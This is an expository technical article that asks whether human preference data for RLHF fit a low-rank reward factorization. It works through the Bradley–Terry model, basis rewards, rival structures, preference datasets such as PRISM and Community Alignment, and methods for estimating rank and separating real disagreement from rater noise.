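# Do human preferences share a low-rank reward structure? Evidence from preference data

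## What the low-rank assumption says

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of their output. A rater reads a prompt and two responses to it and marks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward function, which assigns a number to every response, and then train the language model to produce responses that score high. The standard method fits one reward function for everybody, while personalized RLHF fits one for each rater. Much of the theory of personalized RLHF, and several working systems, assume that every rater's reward function is a weighted sum of the same few basis rewards. A table of such rewards, with a row for each rater and a column for each response, is a low-rank matrix.

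### From comparisons to rewards

The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(x, a) and r(x, b) are the rewards of responses a and b to prompt x, then

P(a over b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Developers fit the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable by minimizing the sum of log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen))) over all comparisons. Because the formula depends only on the gap between two rewards, adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no prediction, so that constant cannot be determined from comparisons.

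With a single reward function, the formula can only treat disagreement as noise. If 60% of choices go to response a, the fitted gap is about 0.4 whether each rater chooses a 60% of the time, or 60% of raters always choose a and the rest always choose b. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) object to the standard model for this reason in *PAL*, arguing that differences between raters reflect different preferences, not just errors in reading one common ranking. The remedy is to give each rater i a separate reward function r_i and keep the rest of the formula the same.

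### The factorization

The low-rank assumption is a restriction on those separate functions:

r_i(x, y) = w_i·φ(x, y) = w_i1 φ_1(x, y) + … + w_iK φ_K(x, y).

The functions φ_1 to φ_K are the basis rewards, which are the same for all raters. The numbers in w_i are the rater weights. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, apply this equation to language models. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) also uses it, and gives conciseness and formality as examples of what a basis reward might score.

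Bose and colleagues take the idea from collaborative ranking, a technique for working out people's preferences over a whole catalogue when each person has compared only a few items. Collaborative ranking assumes that P = WR, where P is the N × M matrix of rewards, with a row for each rater and a column for each item. W (N × K) holds each rater's weights on the basis rewards, and R (K × M) holds each item's score on each basis reward. The rank of P is the smallest K for which such a factorization exists, which is the number of basis rewards needed to write every rater's reward exactly. The rank includes whatever the raters have in common, and subtracting the average rater from every row lowers it by at most one.

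An invented example has two basis rewards, detail and warmth, and four responses to one prompt.

| | Weight on detail | Weight on warmth | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Detail* | | | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| *Warmth* | | | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Rater 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Rater 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Rater 3 | 1 | −1 | 4 | 1 | −3 | 0 |

The three raters each order the responses differently, and rater 3 dislikes warmth. The matrix still has rank two, because rater 3's row equals three times rater 1's row minus twice rater 2's row. Under the Bradley–Terry model, rater 1 chooses B over A 73% of the time, rater 2 95% of the time and rater 3 5% of the time.

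A fourth rater has two unknown weights, one for detail and one for warmth. Two exact reward gaps are enough to find them, but only if the second gap can't be worked out from the first. The difference between A and B is 1 on detail and −2 on warmth, and the difference between C and D is −1 and 2. The rater's reward gap between C and D is therefore the negative of the gap between A and B, so it adds no information. The gap between B and C would provide the missing information.

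Bose and colleagues count the possible language-model responses as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the text length, which is far too many to store a column of R for each. They therefore replace the columns with functions that compute a score from the text: a linear map on the features a trained reward model extracts, a small neural network on those features, or a reward model whose earlier layers they also adjust. The low-rank assumption restricts only how raters differ from one another, so each basis reward can be arbitrarily complex.

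### What sharing saves

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, represent each response by 4,096 features and tune their method with eight basis rewards. A separate linear reward for each of 1,000 raters would take 1,000 × 4,096 = 4,096,000 parameters. If each rater's reward is instead a weighted sum of eight shared basis rewards, the basis rewards take 4,096 × 8 = 32,768 parameters and the rater weights take 1,000 × 8 = 8,000. The total is 40,768, about 1% as many. Each additional rater adds 8 parameters instead of 4,096.

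The saving in answers matters more than the saving in storage. Shenfeld and colleagues say that a separate model typically needs thousands of comparisons per person, and they aim to find a new person's weights with 10 to 20 questions. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) addresses the same problem, that separate models overfit and a single shared model misses individual preferences, but does so by learning a common starting point for each rater's model. The shortage of answers is therefore a reason to share something between raters, but not evidence that what they share is a small basis.

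The basis rewards and weights are not unique, because multiplying the basis rewards by any invertible K × K matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every prediction unchanged. In the example, "detail plus warmth" and "detail minus warmth" would work as well as detail and warmth. The data can determine each rater's total reward and the space that the basis rewards span, but a label on a single basis reward is an interpretation. Eldagla and colleagues therefore report only quantities that don't depend on the choice of basis. They split each rater's weights into a population part and a personal deviation, w_i = w̄ + δ_i, so that setting every δ_i to zero gives all raters the same reward.

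### Rival structures and the rank each implies

Several quite different pictures of human disagreement lead to a low-rank matrix, and a few do not.

| Structure | Reward of rater i | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| One reward for all | r(x, y) | 1 |
| Raters differ only in sharpness | γ_i s(x, y) | 1 |
| T discrete types | the reward of i's type | at most T |
| Continuous subspace | w_i·φ(x, y) | at most K |
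| Ideal points in d dimensions | minus the squared distance to i's ideal | at most d + 1 in comparisons |
| Item-specific taste | an unrelated number for each response | up to the number of raters or of items, whichever is smaller |
| Weights that change with the topic | w_i(topic)·φ(x, y) | at most K within a topic, up to K times the number of topics overall |

**Sharpness.** *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a model in which all raters perceive the same scores s but with different amounts of noise. Rater i chooses a over b with probability σ(γ_i(s_a − s_b)). At a score gap of 1, a careful rater with γ = 3 picks the better item 95% of the time, and a careless one with γ = 0.5 picks it 62% of the time. Every row of the reward matrix is a multiple of the same row, so the rank is still one. The model also allows negative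 γ, for adversarial raters who report the reverse of the common order. Raters can therefore contradict each other in a rank-one model, and differences in their weights need not mean that their tastes differ in kind. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) still includes the model among its baselines.

Rank also depends on whether it is measured in probabilities or rewards, and the low-rank assumption in RLHF concerns rewards. Jin and colleagues contrast their model with an older one, CrowdBT, in which rater i answers according to the common Bradley–Terry probability p with chance η_i and otherwise gives the opposite answer. The resulting probability differs from one half by (2η_i − 1)(p − ½). These differences have rank one across raters and comparisons, but the rewards do not, because the log-odds level off at a ceiling that differs from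 rater to rater.

**Types.** If the population falls into T groups with one reward function each, every row of W has a single 1 and otherwise zeros. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) takes this approach and trains separate reward models for groups of workers. The rank of the reward structure can be smaller than T. Two groups with exactly opposite rewards give rank one, and five groups whose rewards all lie in one plane give rank two. Rank alone therefore cannot distinguish types from a continuum. That requires checking whether the rater weights form clusters or spread continuously.

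**Ideal points.** The model of Clyde Coombs, from 1950, places items and raters in the same space and lets each rater prefer whatever lies nearer to a personal ideal u_i. Massimino and Davenport (2018), in *As you like it*, expand the squared distances for a comparison of a with b:

‖u_i − b‖² − ‖u_i − a‖² = 2(a − b)·u_i + ‖b‖² − ‖a‖².

The term ‖u_i‖² appears in both distances and cancels. The reward difference is then the inner product of d + 1 numbers that describe the rater, (u_i, 1), and d + 1 numbers that describe the pair, (2(a − b), ‖b‖² − ‖a‖²), so the matrix of reward differences has rank at most d + 1. The rewards before subtraction still contain −‖u_i‖² and can reach rank d + 2, but that extra term is constant for each rater and cannot be recovered from comparisons.

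Massimino and Davenport nonetheless treat ideal points as distinct from a low-rank model, since too much of an attribute can be as bad as too little. If a rater's ideal length is 3 and reward is the negative squared distance from it, responses of length 1, 3 and 5 get rewards of −4, 0 and −4. No multiple of length peaks in the middle. But with squared length as a second feature, 6 × length − length² gives 5, 9 and 5, which have the same gaps as the original rewards. Ideal points in one dimension can therefore be written as a rank-two model. Not every such model has an ideal point, because free weights on length and squared length also allow a rater to prefer very short and very long responses to those in between. The argument also requires squared distance. With plain distance, these two features are not enough, and the matrix can have full rank.

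**Item-specific taste.** *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) describes three ways people can differ. They may agree on which end of each shared dimension is better but put different emphasis on the dimensions. They may differ by a linear transform, which lets some of them prefer the opposite end. Or they may have reactions to particular items that no position on the shared dimensions predicts, as when someone loves a joke because of a family memory. Such reactions add a column of unrelated numbers for every item, so they have no short description. This structure is the real alternative to low rank, but it is hard to test because an idiosyncratic reaction reported only once looks the same as noise.

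A rater's weights may change with the prompt, as when someone wants warmth in advice about a bereavement but not in an answer to a tax question. The matrix may have rank K within each topic, but if the weights for one topic do not determine those for another, the ranks add up when the topics are combined. Data from a single topic would then make the population look simpler than it is. The rank stays at most K if only the basis rewards depend on the prompt. In PAL-B, a version of the model by Chen and colleagues, each rater's preference vector varies with the prompt, but it is a mixture of K shared prompt-dependent vectors with fixed weights for each rater. Bose and colleagues show that this is a special case of r_i = w_i·φ. If the weights depend on the text but not on the rater, everyone has the same reward and the rank is one.

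### Non-negative and signed weights

Bose and colleagues require each rater's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, so each rater is a mixture of basis rewards. Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues allow negative weights too. With a single basis reward (K = 1), weights that sum to one make all raters identical. Non-negative weights without that condition let raters differ only in the sharpness of their preferences, while signed weights also let them have opposite preferences. Eldagla and colleagues point out that one basis reward v with signed weights covers the same rewards as the two basis rewards v and −v with non-negative weights.

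*Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) proves that non-negative weights require at most one more basis reward than weights of either sign. The proof adds a basis reward equal to minus the sum of the others. The enlarged set sums to zero, so adding the same constant to all of a rater's weights doesn't change the rater's reward, and a large enough constant makes every weight non-negative. In the example above, the third basis reward is −(detail + warmth). Rater 3's weights of 1 and −1 become 1, −1 and 0, and adding 1 to each gives 2, 0 and 1. The reward is the same as before, because 2 × detail − (detail + warmth) = detail − warmth. The extra basis reward is unnecessary only when all raters' rewards lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin, which means that all raters agree on some direction.

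The effect of requiring non-negative weights depends on where the basis comes from. If a developer chooses the basis rewards in advance, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, the requirement rules out a rater who prefers less of either. If the method learns the basis from the data, it can learn both a direction and its opposite, so Higashi warns that a model restricted to same-sign weights may still partly fit reversed preferences. A good fit with non-negative weights on a learned basis is therefore not evidence that raters agree about which end of each scale is better.

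### How low is low

A small change can break exact low rank. Changing rater 3's reward for response D from 0 to 0.1 raises the rank of the example to three, and noise likewise raises the rank of any matrix of measured ratings. A claim about people can therefore only be that their rewards are approximately low rank, meaning that a few basis rewards capture most of the variation between raters. The matrix's spectrum, the list of its singular values in falling order, shows how much each further dimension adds. *Why are Big Data Matrices Approximately Low Rank?* (Udell and Townsend, 2017) uses a stricter criterion, the ε-rank, which is the smallest rank of any matrix that matches every entry to within ε. The altered example has an ε-rank of two at ε = 0.1. A basis can capture most of the total variation even if a few raters' tastes lie wholly outside it, whereas the ε-rank criterion limits the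 error for every rater.

If a reward matrix for 1,000 raters has rank 8, that is a fact about the people or the responses they saw, because theorems like Udell and Townsend's give no reason to expect a rank that small. Udell and Townsend argue that large data matrices tend to be approximately low rank for mathematical reasons, provided their entries depend smoothly on hidden traits of the rows and columns, however many traits there are. If that held in general, low rank would be nearly automatic and would reveal little about human taste. But Budzinskiy (2024), in *When big data actually are low-rank*, found that the rank bound in their theorem does depend on the number of traits, through constants that grow very fast. He proved versions without that dependence only for narrower classes, including suitable functions of an inner product or a distance. Even for these classes, the guaranteed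 rank is low only relative to the size of the matrix. For plain inner products at ε = 0.1, it is 21,713 for a matrix with 100,000 rows and columns.

The other standard for judging whether a rank is low is the number of answers per rater. Massimino and Davenport show that the number of comparisons needed to locate one rater's ideal point among known items grows roughly in proportion to the number of dimensions and does not depend on the number of items. Wang, So and Vinayak (2024), in *Metric Learning from Limited Pairwise Preference Comparisons*, note that with far fewer comparisons than dimensions it is impossible to locate a rater's ideal point, even if we already know how raters perceive distance. Fifty basis rewards are few compared with 4,096 features or a million responses, but many for an unseen rater who answers 15 questions after the basis is fixed, since each answer gives at most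 one bit of information.

Adding more raters does not always make up for having few comparisons from each. Wang and colleagues prove that if each rater supplies no more comparisons than there are dimensions, and the items have no special structure, even infinitely many raters reveal nothing about their shared distance measure, because each rater adds at least as many unknowns as comparisons. This limit does not apply when the items cluster in low-dimensional subspaces. A similar limit applies to basis rewards. If a rater gives K or fewer answers, K free weights can be chosen to reproduce them under almost any basis. Such raters therefore cannot help distinguish one basis of size K from another unless the analyst assumes something about how weights are distributed across the population.

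## Which preference datasets can test it

A dataset needs four properties to test the low-rank assumption. It must show which rater gave each answer, because pooled answers hide differences between raters. Each rater must give more answers than there are basis rewards. Different raters must judge the same pairs of responses (overlap). Finally, some raters must judge the same pair more than once, so that analysts can distinguish an unusual taste from a mistake. None of the datasets below has all four properties in quantity.

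### Why rank depends on overlap

Suppose rater 1 compares responses A and B to one prompt, and rater 2 compares responses C and D to another. For simplicity, assume each rater's answer reveals the exact difference between the rewards they assign to the two responses.

| | A − B | C − D |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 2 | ? |
| Rater 2 | ? | −1 |

Suppose one rater scores only the first of two responses, giving it a reward of 2, and another scores only the second, giving it −1. A matrix with a row for each rater and a column for each response then has two blanks. Filling them so that both rows contain 2 and −1 gives two identical raters and a matrix of rank one, while filling them with zeros gives rank two. Both matrices fit the data perfectly. Adding raters doesn't help if each response still has only one rater, because an analyst can copy that rater's reward into every other row, giving everyone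 the same reward function. Such data can never rule out rank one, however much the raters disagree.

Overlap between raters' pairs removes this freedom. If rater 1 also judges C against D, with a gap of 1, and rater 2 also judges A against B, with a gap of 2, the rows are (2, 1) and (2, −1). Neither is a multiple of the other, so the rank is two. The simplest evidence against rank K comes from K + 1 raters who all judged the same K + 1 pairs. To show that eight basis rewards are too few, an analyst would need nine raters with nine pairs in common, or a longer chain of partial overlaps.

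Features of the responses make it possible to compare raters who judged different pairs. Suppose rater 1 prefers A to B and rater 2 prefers D to C, where A and C are long and B and D are shorter by the same amount. If reward depends only on length, rater 1 must also prefer C to D, and rater 2 must prefer B to A, so the two disagree. But if A and B explain a theorem while C and D offer condolences, both raters may like long explanations and short condolences. Adding a feature for the topic would then remove the disagreement. The estimated rank therefore describes only the part of taste that the features capture. It leaves out preferences for particular responses, because two responses with the same features must get the same reward.

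The link between items weakens as the number of features grows. Bose and colleagues fit their model to PRISM, a dataset described below, using 4,096 features and about 2,470 training comparisons, an average of 3.84 from each of 643 raters. With fewer comparisons than features, a single linear reward for everybody can generally fit every comparison, so any evidence that these raters differ has to come from predictions of held-out answers.

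### What the datasets contain

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and recorded 8,011 conversations between them and 21 language models. Most raters held six conversations. Raters wrote their own opening prompts, received up to four responses from different models, and scored each response on a slider from 1 to 100. The model with the highest score continued the conversation, and the rater scored two of its responses at every later turn. Each score is linked to a pseudonymous rater ID. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalized fine-tuning with human and simulated users, uses the same data and notes that few datasets have the features such work requires.

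PRISM's raters chose their own prompts, so they seldom judged responses to the same one. Some prompts did coincide by chance. Kirk and colleagues found 7 religious and 7 irreligious raters who had all asked, in effect, "Does God exist?", and differences in preference persisted in such groups. But each rater received newly generated responses from a changing selection of models, so sharing a prompt does not give raters the same pair of responses to compare.

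Treating the 21 models as the items can recover some overlap. The average rater scored 14 of them, which fills two-thirds of the table. But the table's rank cannot exceed 21, and the table describes tastes for models, not for responses. The topics raters choose also affect the scores. In Kirk and colleagues' example, if men ask more about aliens and one model handles that subject badly, the model will look unpopular with men.

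Community Alignment has more overlap. The dataset, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), contains 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. In each comparison, the rater picked the best of four responses. The median rater completed 26 conversations and 67 comparisons, compared with 6 and 19 in PRISM. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten raters judged the same set of responses. Coverage is still thin. Ten raters per prompt would fill 0.3% of a table of raters by prompts (25,820 of 9.3 million cells), or about seven shared prompts per rater. Overlap also stops after the opening turn, because raters wrote the later prompts themselves.

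The Reddit TL;DR data, by contrast, have many comparisons per person but few people. Workers chose between two summaries of a Reddit post, and every comparison has a worker ID. Bose and colleagues dropped workers with fewer than 50 annotations, which left 40 workers with an average of about 4,000 pairs each. They learned the basis rewards from 20 of these workers. Each person supplied ample data, but with only 20 people it is impossible to detect a rank above 20. A taste that one person in a hundred has will probably be missing from the sample.

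Anthropic HH, a widely used set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, cannot test the assumption. Zhang and colleagues count 169,352 comparisons from 115 raters, with one rater per prompt and no published rater IDs. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) uses the dataset as a relatively homogeneous control case because it has no demographic or subgroup labels, but missing labels don't show that raters agree. The paper's model also estimates how much the strength of preference varies between comparisons. Without rater IDs, this variation could come from the raters or from the prompts.

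The most complete tables come from safety research. *DICES Dataset* (2023) includes 350 chatbot conversations, each rated for safety by 123 raters, though its creators flagged some raters for poor quality. In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harmfulness of all 150 prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. These tables have no gaps, but they contain judgments of harm, not choices between responses. Strict raters also give higher harm scores throughout, and this constant difference can add a dimension to ratings, though not to comparisons, unless the analyst subtracts each rater's mean.

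The preference datasets with the most judgments per item are recent. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 31,250 annotations of responses to open-ended requests, with 25 people judging each item, and found that they often disagreed. In *HEART* (2026), 15 people compared each pair of emotional-support replies, for 42,000 comparisons in total. Many judgments of one item measure how much people disagree about it, but the rank depends on how disagreements are related across items. Estimating the rank therefore requires the same people to judge many items and keep the same ID throughout. In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) meet this condition, but with only two groups of five professional designers, who compared AI-generated graphic designs.

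| Dataset | Raters | Judgments per rater | Overlap | Repeats | Rater IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | median 19 | by chance | a few, by accident | yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | median 67 | 10 or more raters on 2,582 prompts | none reported | yes |
| Reddit TL;DR, as filtered by Bose and colleagues | 40 | about 4,000 | no figure given | none reported | yes |
| Anthropic HH | 115 | about 1,470 on average | none | untraceable | no |
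| DICES-350 | 123 | 350 safety ratings | complete | none reported | yes |
| PluriHarms | 100 | 150 harm ratings | complete | similar prompts only | yes |
| TASTE | 5 in each of 2 groups | 1,920 or 2,400 | complete within a group | none reported | yes |

A preference table can also have few missing entries because models, rather than people, supplied some of the ratings. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) required at least two annotators per response and noted that many open datasets with diverse raters don't meet this condition. In part of its data, the annotators are reward models whose scores count as votes.

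### Telling disagreement from noise

*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) distinguishes noise, caused by inattention or unclear instructions, from signal, which comes from raters' beliefs and experiences. Both make raters differ, so having several raters judge the same pair is not enough to separate them, but having each rater judge it again can help. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. Slight preferences were so unstable that the researchers tested models only on pairs where the rater had called one response much better.

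How often raters repeat their own answers limits how well any model can predict them. If a rater picks one side with probability p each time, independently, two answers match with probability p² + (1 − p)². A match rate of 68% gives p = 0.8, so even a model that always picked the side each rater favors would predict only 80% of answers. If some pairs are easy and others are close calls, the limit is lower, between 68% and 80%. With only 75 comparisons, the match rate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, so these limits are rough.

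Split-half reliability is easier to measure because it needs no second session. The researcher divides the data at random and checks whether both halves give the same result. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chatbot responses, reports split-half reliabilities of 0.975 and 0.966 for overall preferences, with the caution that these are not a ceiling on human performance. Both figures measure the average preference, which can be stable even when individual preferences are not. If the ratings of two individuals correlate at ρ, the averages of two groups of n people correlate at nρ / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With 100 people in each group, a correlation of only 0.28 between individuals is enough for 0.975. For a rank estimate, the relevant split is within each rater. The researcher fits the rater's weights separately to each half of the rater's answers and checks whether the two sets of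 weights match.

Zhu and colleagues compare agreement between designers in TASTE with the agreement expected from random answers. Each designer compared four images for every prompt, two at a time, and the researchers turned the six choices into a ranking. The rankings covered nine criteria, such as typography and color harmony, with 80 prompts each. Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings that is zero on average for random raters, ranged from 0.103 to 0.224 between designers, depending on the criterion. The researchers found about the same agreement among people ranking sushi (0.144) or films (0.216), and more among people judging photo-style images (0.302).

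The designers also agreed with each other more often than chance would predict. Five raters choosing at random would split three to two on 62.5% of pairs, but the designers did so on only 46.6%. The designers split four to one on 36.1% and were unanimous on 17.3%. Zhu and colleagues calculate that a single designer agrees with the panel's majority 74.1% of the time, and they treat this as a ceiling for models. But that majority includes the designer's own vote, so even random raters would agree with it 68.75% of the time. A designer agrees with the majority of the other four only about 60% of the time, counting ties as half.

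Finally, Zhu and colleagues count cycles, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Three equal factions that rank the options ABC, BCA and CAB would produce such a cycle. If five raters ranked four images at random, a cycle would appear for 21.1% of prompts. In TASTE, the rate was between 6.2% and 15.0%, and it was significantly below the random rate for four of the nine criteria. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the designers share one weak order with individual noise, and that the data rule out factions.

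That goes too far, because having few cycles is compatible with more than one basis reward. If four designers rank the images ABCD and the fifth ranks them DCBA, there is no cycle and the average τ is 0.2, even though the fifth designer's taste is consistent and opposite. An odd number of raters with ideal points along a single line also never produces a cycle, although their rewards have rank two by the algebra in section one. In the group that judged aesthetics, one designer belonged to the most-disagreeing pair on all five criteria. Without repeated judgments, nobody can tell whether that designer was careless or had different taste.

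### How often raters contradict themselves

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that researchers should establish whether raters' answers are preferences at all before modeling how preferences differ. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of very similar prompts scored by the same rater, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart out of 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%). The median rater's inconsistency rate was 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The PRISM median can be so far above the 19.9% rate for all pairs only if the more consistent raters supplied most of the pairs.

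Among the inconsistent PRISM cases, 44 involved the same model giving an identical response to an identical prompt, and the scores differed by 35 points on average. One rater scored a greeting in reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes, meaning that the rater had no preference to report, and 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant. They attributed four to measurement problems and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Because they looked only at inconsistent cases, the 57% rate of non-attitudes does not apply to PRISM scores as a whole.

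PluriHarms has no identical repeats, so the comparison uses seven pairs of similar prompts. For the three pairs with the same meaning, raters' two scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. In the other four pairs, one prompt was more harmful and should have received a higher score, so the pooled rate of 35.7% includes differences that are not errors. The detailed breakdown also implies about 370 gaps of more than 15 points, not 240, which is another reason to rely on the figures for equivalent prompts.

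Raters can make consistent choices even when their scores vary. For example, a rater in a generous mood may score all four PRISM responses 20 points higher than usual, which leaves every reward gap unchanged. The study therefore shows that the slider scores are unstable, but it is weaker evidence of how often a rater would reverse a comparison. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* provides more direct evidence with its 68% repeat rate, though from only ten people.

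Ghafouri and colleagues also found that more consistent PluriHarms raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency is not symmetric noise. Part of the link between consistency and high scores may be mechanical, though, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Filtering by consistency could then remove lenient raters along with careless ones, and so discard some real variation. They argue that inattention alone does not explain the inconsistency, because it persists among raters who pass attention checks. They acknowledge that whether filtering improves reward models remains untested.

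Unreliable answers can push an estimated rank in either direction. If every cell has independent error, counting all nonzero singular values will give the maximum rank, which is 100 for a table the size of PluriHarms, regardless of what the raters think. Keeping only the dimensions that improve predictions may give too low a rank, because noise hides weak but real differences. Systematic errors are harder to handle because more data does not average them out. For example, if technical wording makes some raters more lenient and has no effect on others, the effect can look just like a basis reward that raters weight differently. Raters with no opinion have reward gaps near zero, so they reduce the variation without adding a dimension.

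### Who answered and what they saw

Even perfectly reliable answers reveal only the differences among the people recruited. PRISM's raters were English-speaking workers on the recruitment platform Prolific, and Kirk and colleagues say the sample leans White, Western and educated, even though it spans 75 countries. Zhang and colleagues hired raters through a data-labeling company's platform and built subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity in each of their five countries. Adding people with other tastes can raise the rank of a reward matrix but never lower it, so a rank found among 40 summary raters or ten designers is at best a lower bound for a wider population.

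The choice of prompts affects how much raters disagree. PRISM asked each person for two conversations on any subject, two about personal values and two about something controversial. Li and colleagues generated 62,612 prompts at 11 levels of harm and selected 150, aiming to take 64% from the three middle levels, where they expected disagreement. Both designs make differences between raters easier to detect but overstate the size of those differences in everyday use. The TL;DR data understate them because they cover a single task.

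The responses may limit the variation most of all. If the two responses in every pair score the same on some basis reward, that reward drops out of every reward gap, and no number of raters or comparisons will reveal it. In PRISM, the models were instructed to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so raters had little chance to show a preference for long answers. In later turns, raters compared two responses from the same model, which Kirk and colleagues found more alike than responses from different models.

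Language models tend to give similar answers even without such limits. Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of these sets, the average similarity between the responses' text embeddings was above 0.8, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired responses. Zhang and colleagues sampled four responses at a time from 21 models and found that only 15% of sets contained a response expressing traditional rather than secular values. When they instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the figure rose to 60%. They used this method for Community Alignment, so its raters could express differences that PRISM's raters often could not.

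Zhang and colleagues also ran a survey with far more overlap than either dataset. They showed each of 15,000 people in the same five countries 20 prompts from a shared set of 60, so about 5,000 people answered each prompt and any two people had six or seven prompts in common on average. But for every prompt, three of the four responses were written to differ along one of four known value dimensions, such as traditional versus secular. The survey is good evidence that people disagree along those dimensions but poor evidence about how many dimensions there are, because the researchers set that number when they chose the responses.

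## How to estimate the rank and what goes wrong

Even with suitable data, an analyst can't calculate the rank from the votes alone, because random error gives almost any table of votes full rank. The analyst instead has to test how many basis rewards improve predictions, and whether the improvement comes from stable differences between people or from something else that extra parameters can fit.

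### The procedure in order

The analyst first fits a single reward function to everyone's answers. Each rater's reward is then this average plus a personal deviation, r_i = r̄ + δ_i·φ. Without this step, the largest dimension would mostly reflect what raters agree on. *Collaboratively Learning Preferences from Ordinal Data* (Oh, Thekumparampil and Xu, 2018) also makes each rater's rewards sum to zero across items, because adding a constant to all of them would not change the comparisons. The rank of the full reward matrix may be one higher than the number of dimensions of deviation, though not if raters differ only in sharpness.

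Next, the analyst fits models with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 dimensions of deviation and compares them with the average reward alone. Each fit minimizes

Σ log(1 + e^(−g)) + (λ/2)(‖W‖² + ‖Φ‖²),

where g is the model's reward gap between the chosen and the rejected response, W holds the raters' deviations, Φ holds the parameters of the basis rewards, and ‖·‖² is a sum of squares. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The penalty stops a rater with three answers from getting extreme weights. The analyst should choose λ separately for each rank, because a penalty that suits two dimensions may be too weak or too strong for 32. The fits also need several random starts. Shenfeld and colleagues report that multiplying unknown weights by unknown basis rewards creates many local optima, and that their results varied widely between runs until they chose the starting point more carefully.

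The analyst then scores every model on two kinds of held-out data. New pairs judged by the training raters test whether a rater's weights carry over to other responses. Unseen raters test whether a basis learned from some people works for others. The analyst fits each unseen rater's weights from a few answers and predicts the rest. A model can do well on new pairs and badly on unseen raters if its basis captures only patterns specific to the training raters. Log loss is a better score than accuracy because it improves when a correct prediction goes from 60% to 90% confidence, while accuracy stays the same. Error bars should come from resampling whole raters, since one person's answers are not independent.

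To check that any gain comes from differences between people, the analyst shuffles the rater identities and repeats the fits. The shuffle has to exchange individual votes among the people who judged the same pair, because swapping all of rater 12's answers with all of rater 40's would only change their names. This preserves each pair's votes and the number of answers per rater, but a rater's answers no longer come from one person. Any gain over the average reward that remains after the shuffle is due to the model's flexibility.

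In datasets where few raters judge the same pairs, such as PRISM, the analyst has to shuffle votes across different pairs, which also breaks the link between raters and topics. Suppose one rater asks only about cooking, and the average reward is inaccurate for cooking. That rater's personal weights can correct this error, so the model will predict votes better with real rater identities than with shuffled ones, even if everybody has the same taste. Shuffling votes only among answers on similar topics reduces the problem.

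The analyst also splits the raters into two random halves, fits each half separately, and compares the spaces that the two sets of basis rewards span. The analyst scores the same pairs with both sets, converts each set of scores into K perpendicular unit vectors (the columns of Q₁ and Q₂), and computes the singular values of Q₁ᵀQ₂. These are the cosines of the angles between the two subspaces, and they all equal one if the subspaces coincide. If the subspaces are unrelated, the average squared cosine with 200 pairs is still K/200 by chance, or 0.16 when K is 32.

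Finally, the analyst tests whether the model leaves any stable taste unexplained. Votes are coded as +1 and −1. Suppose a rater whose true average vote on a pair is μ judges it twice, giving votes y₁ and y₂, and the model predicts an average of m. The product of the residuals, (y₁ − m)(y₂ − m), averages (μ − m)² if the errors on the two occasions are independent and neither vote was in the training data. For example, if μ is 0.6 and m is 0.2, the product averages 0.16. The average product measures stable taste outside the basis, plus any error in estimating the weights and basis rewards.

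This last test needs many repeated pairs. With R repeated pairs, the standard error is roughly 1/√R, so *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, with its 75, could detect only a root-mean-square misfit above about 0.48. With 2,000, the limit falls to about 0.21. Raters who remember their first answer also make the leftover look more stable than it is.

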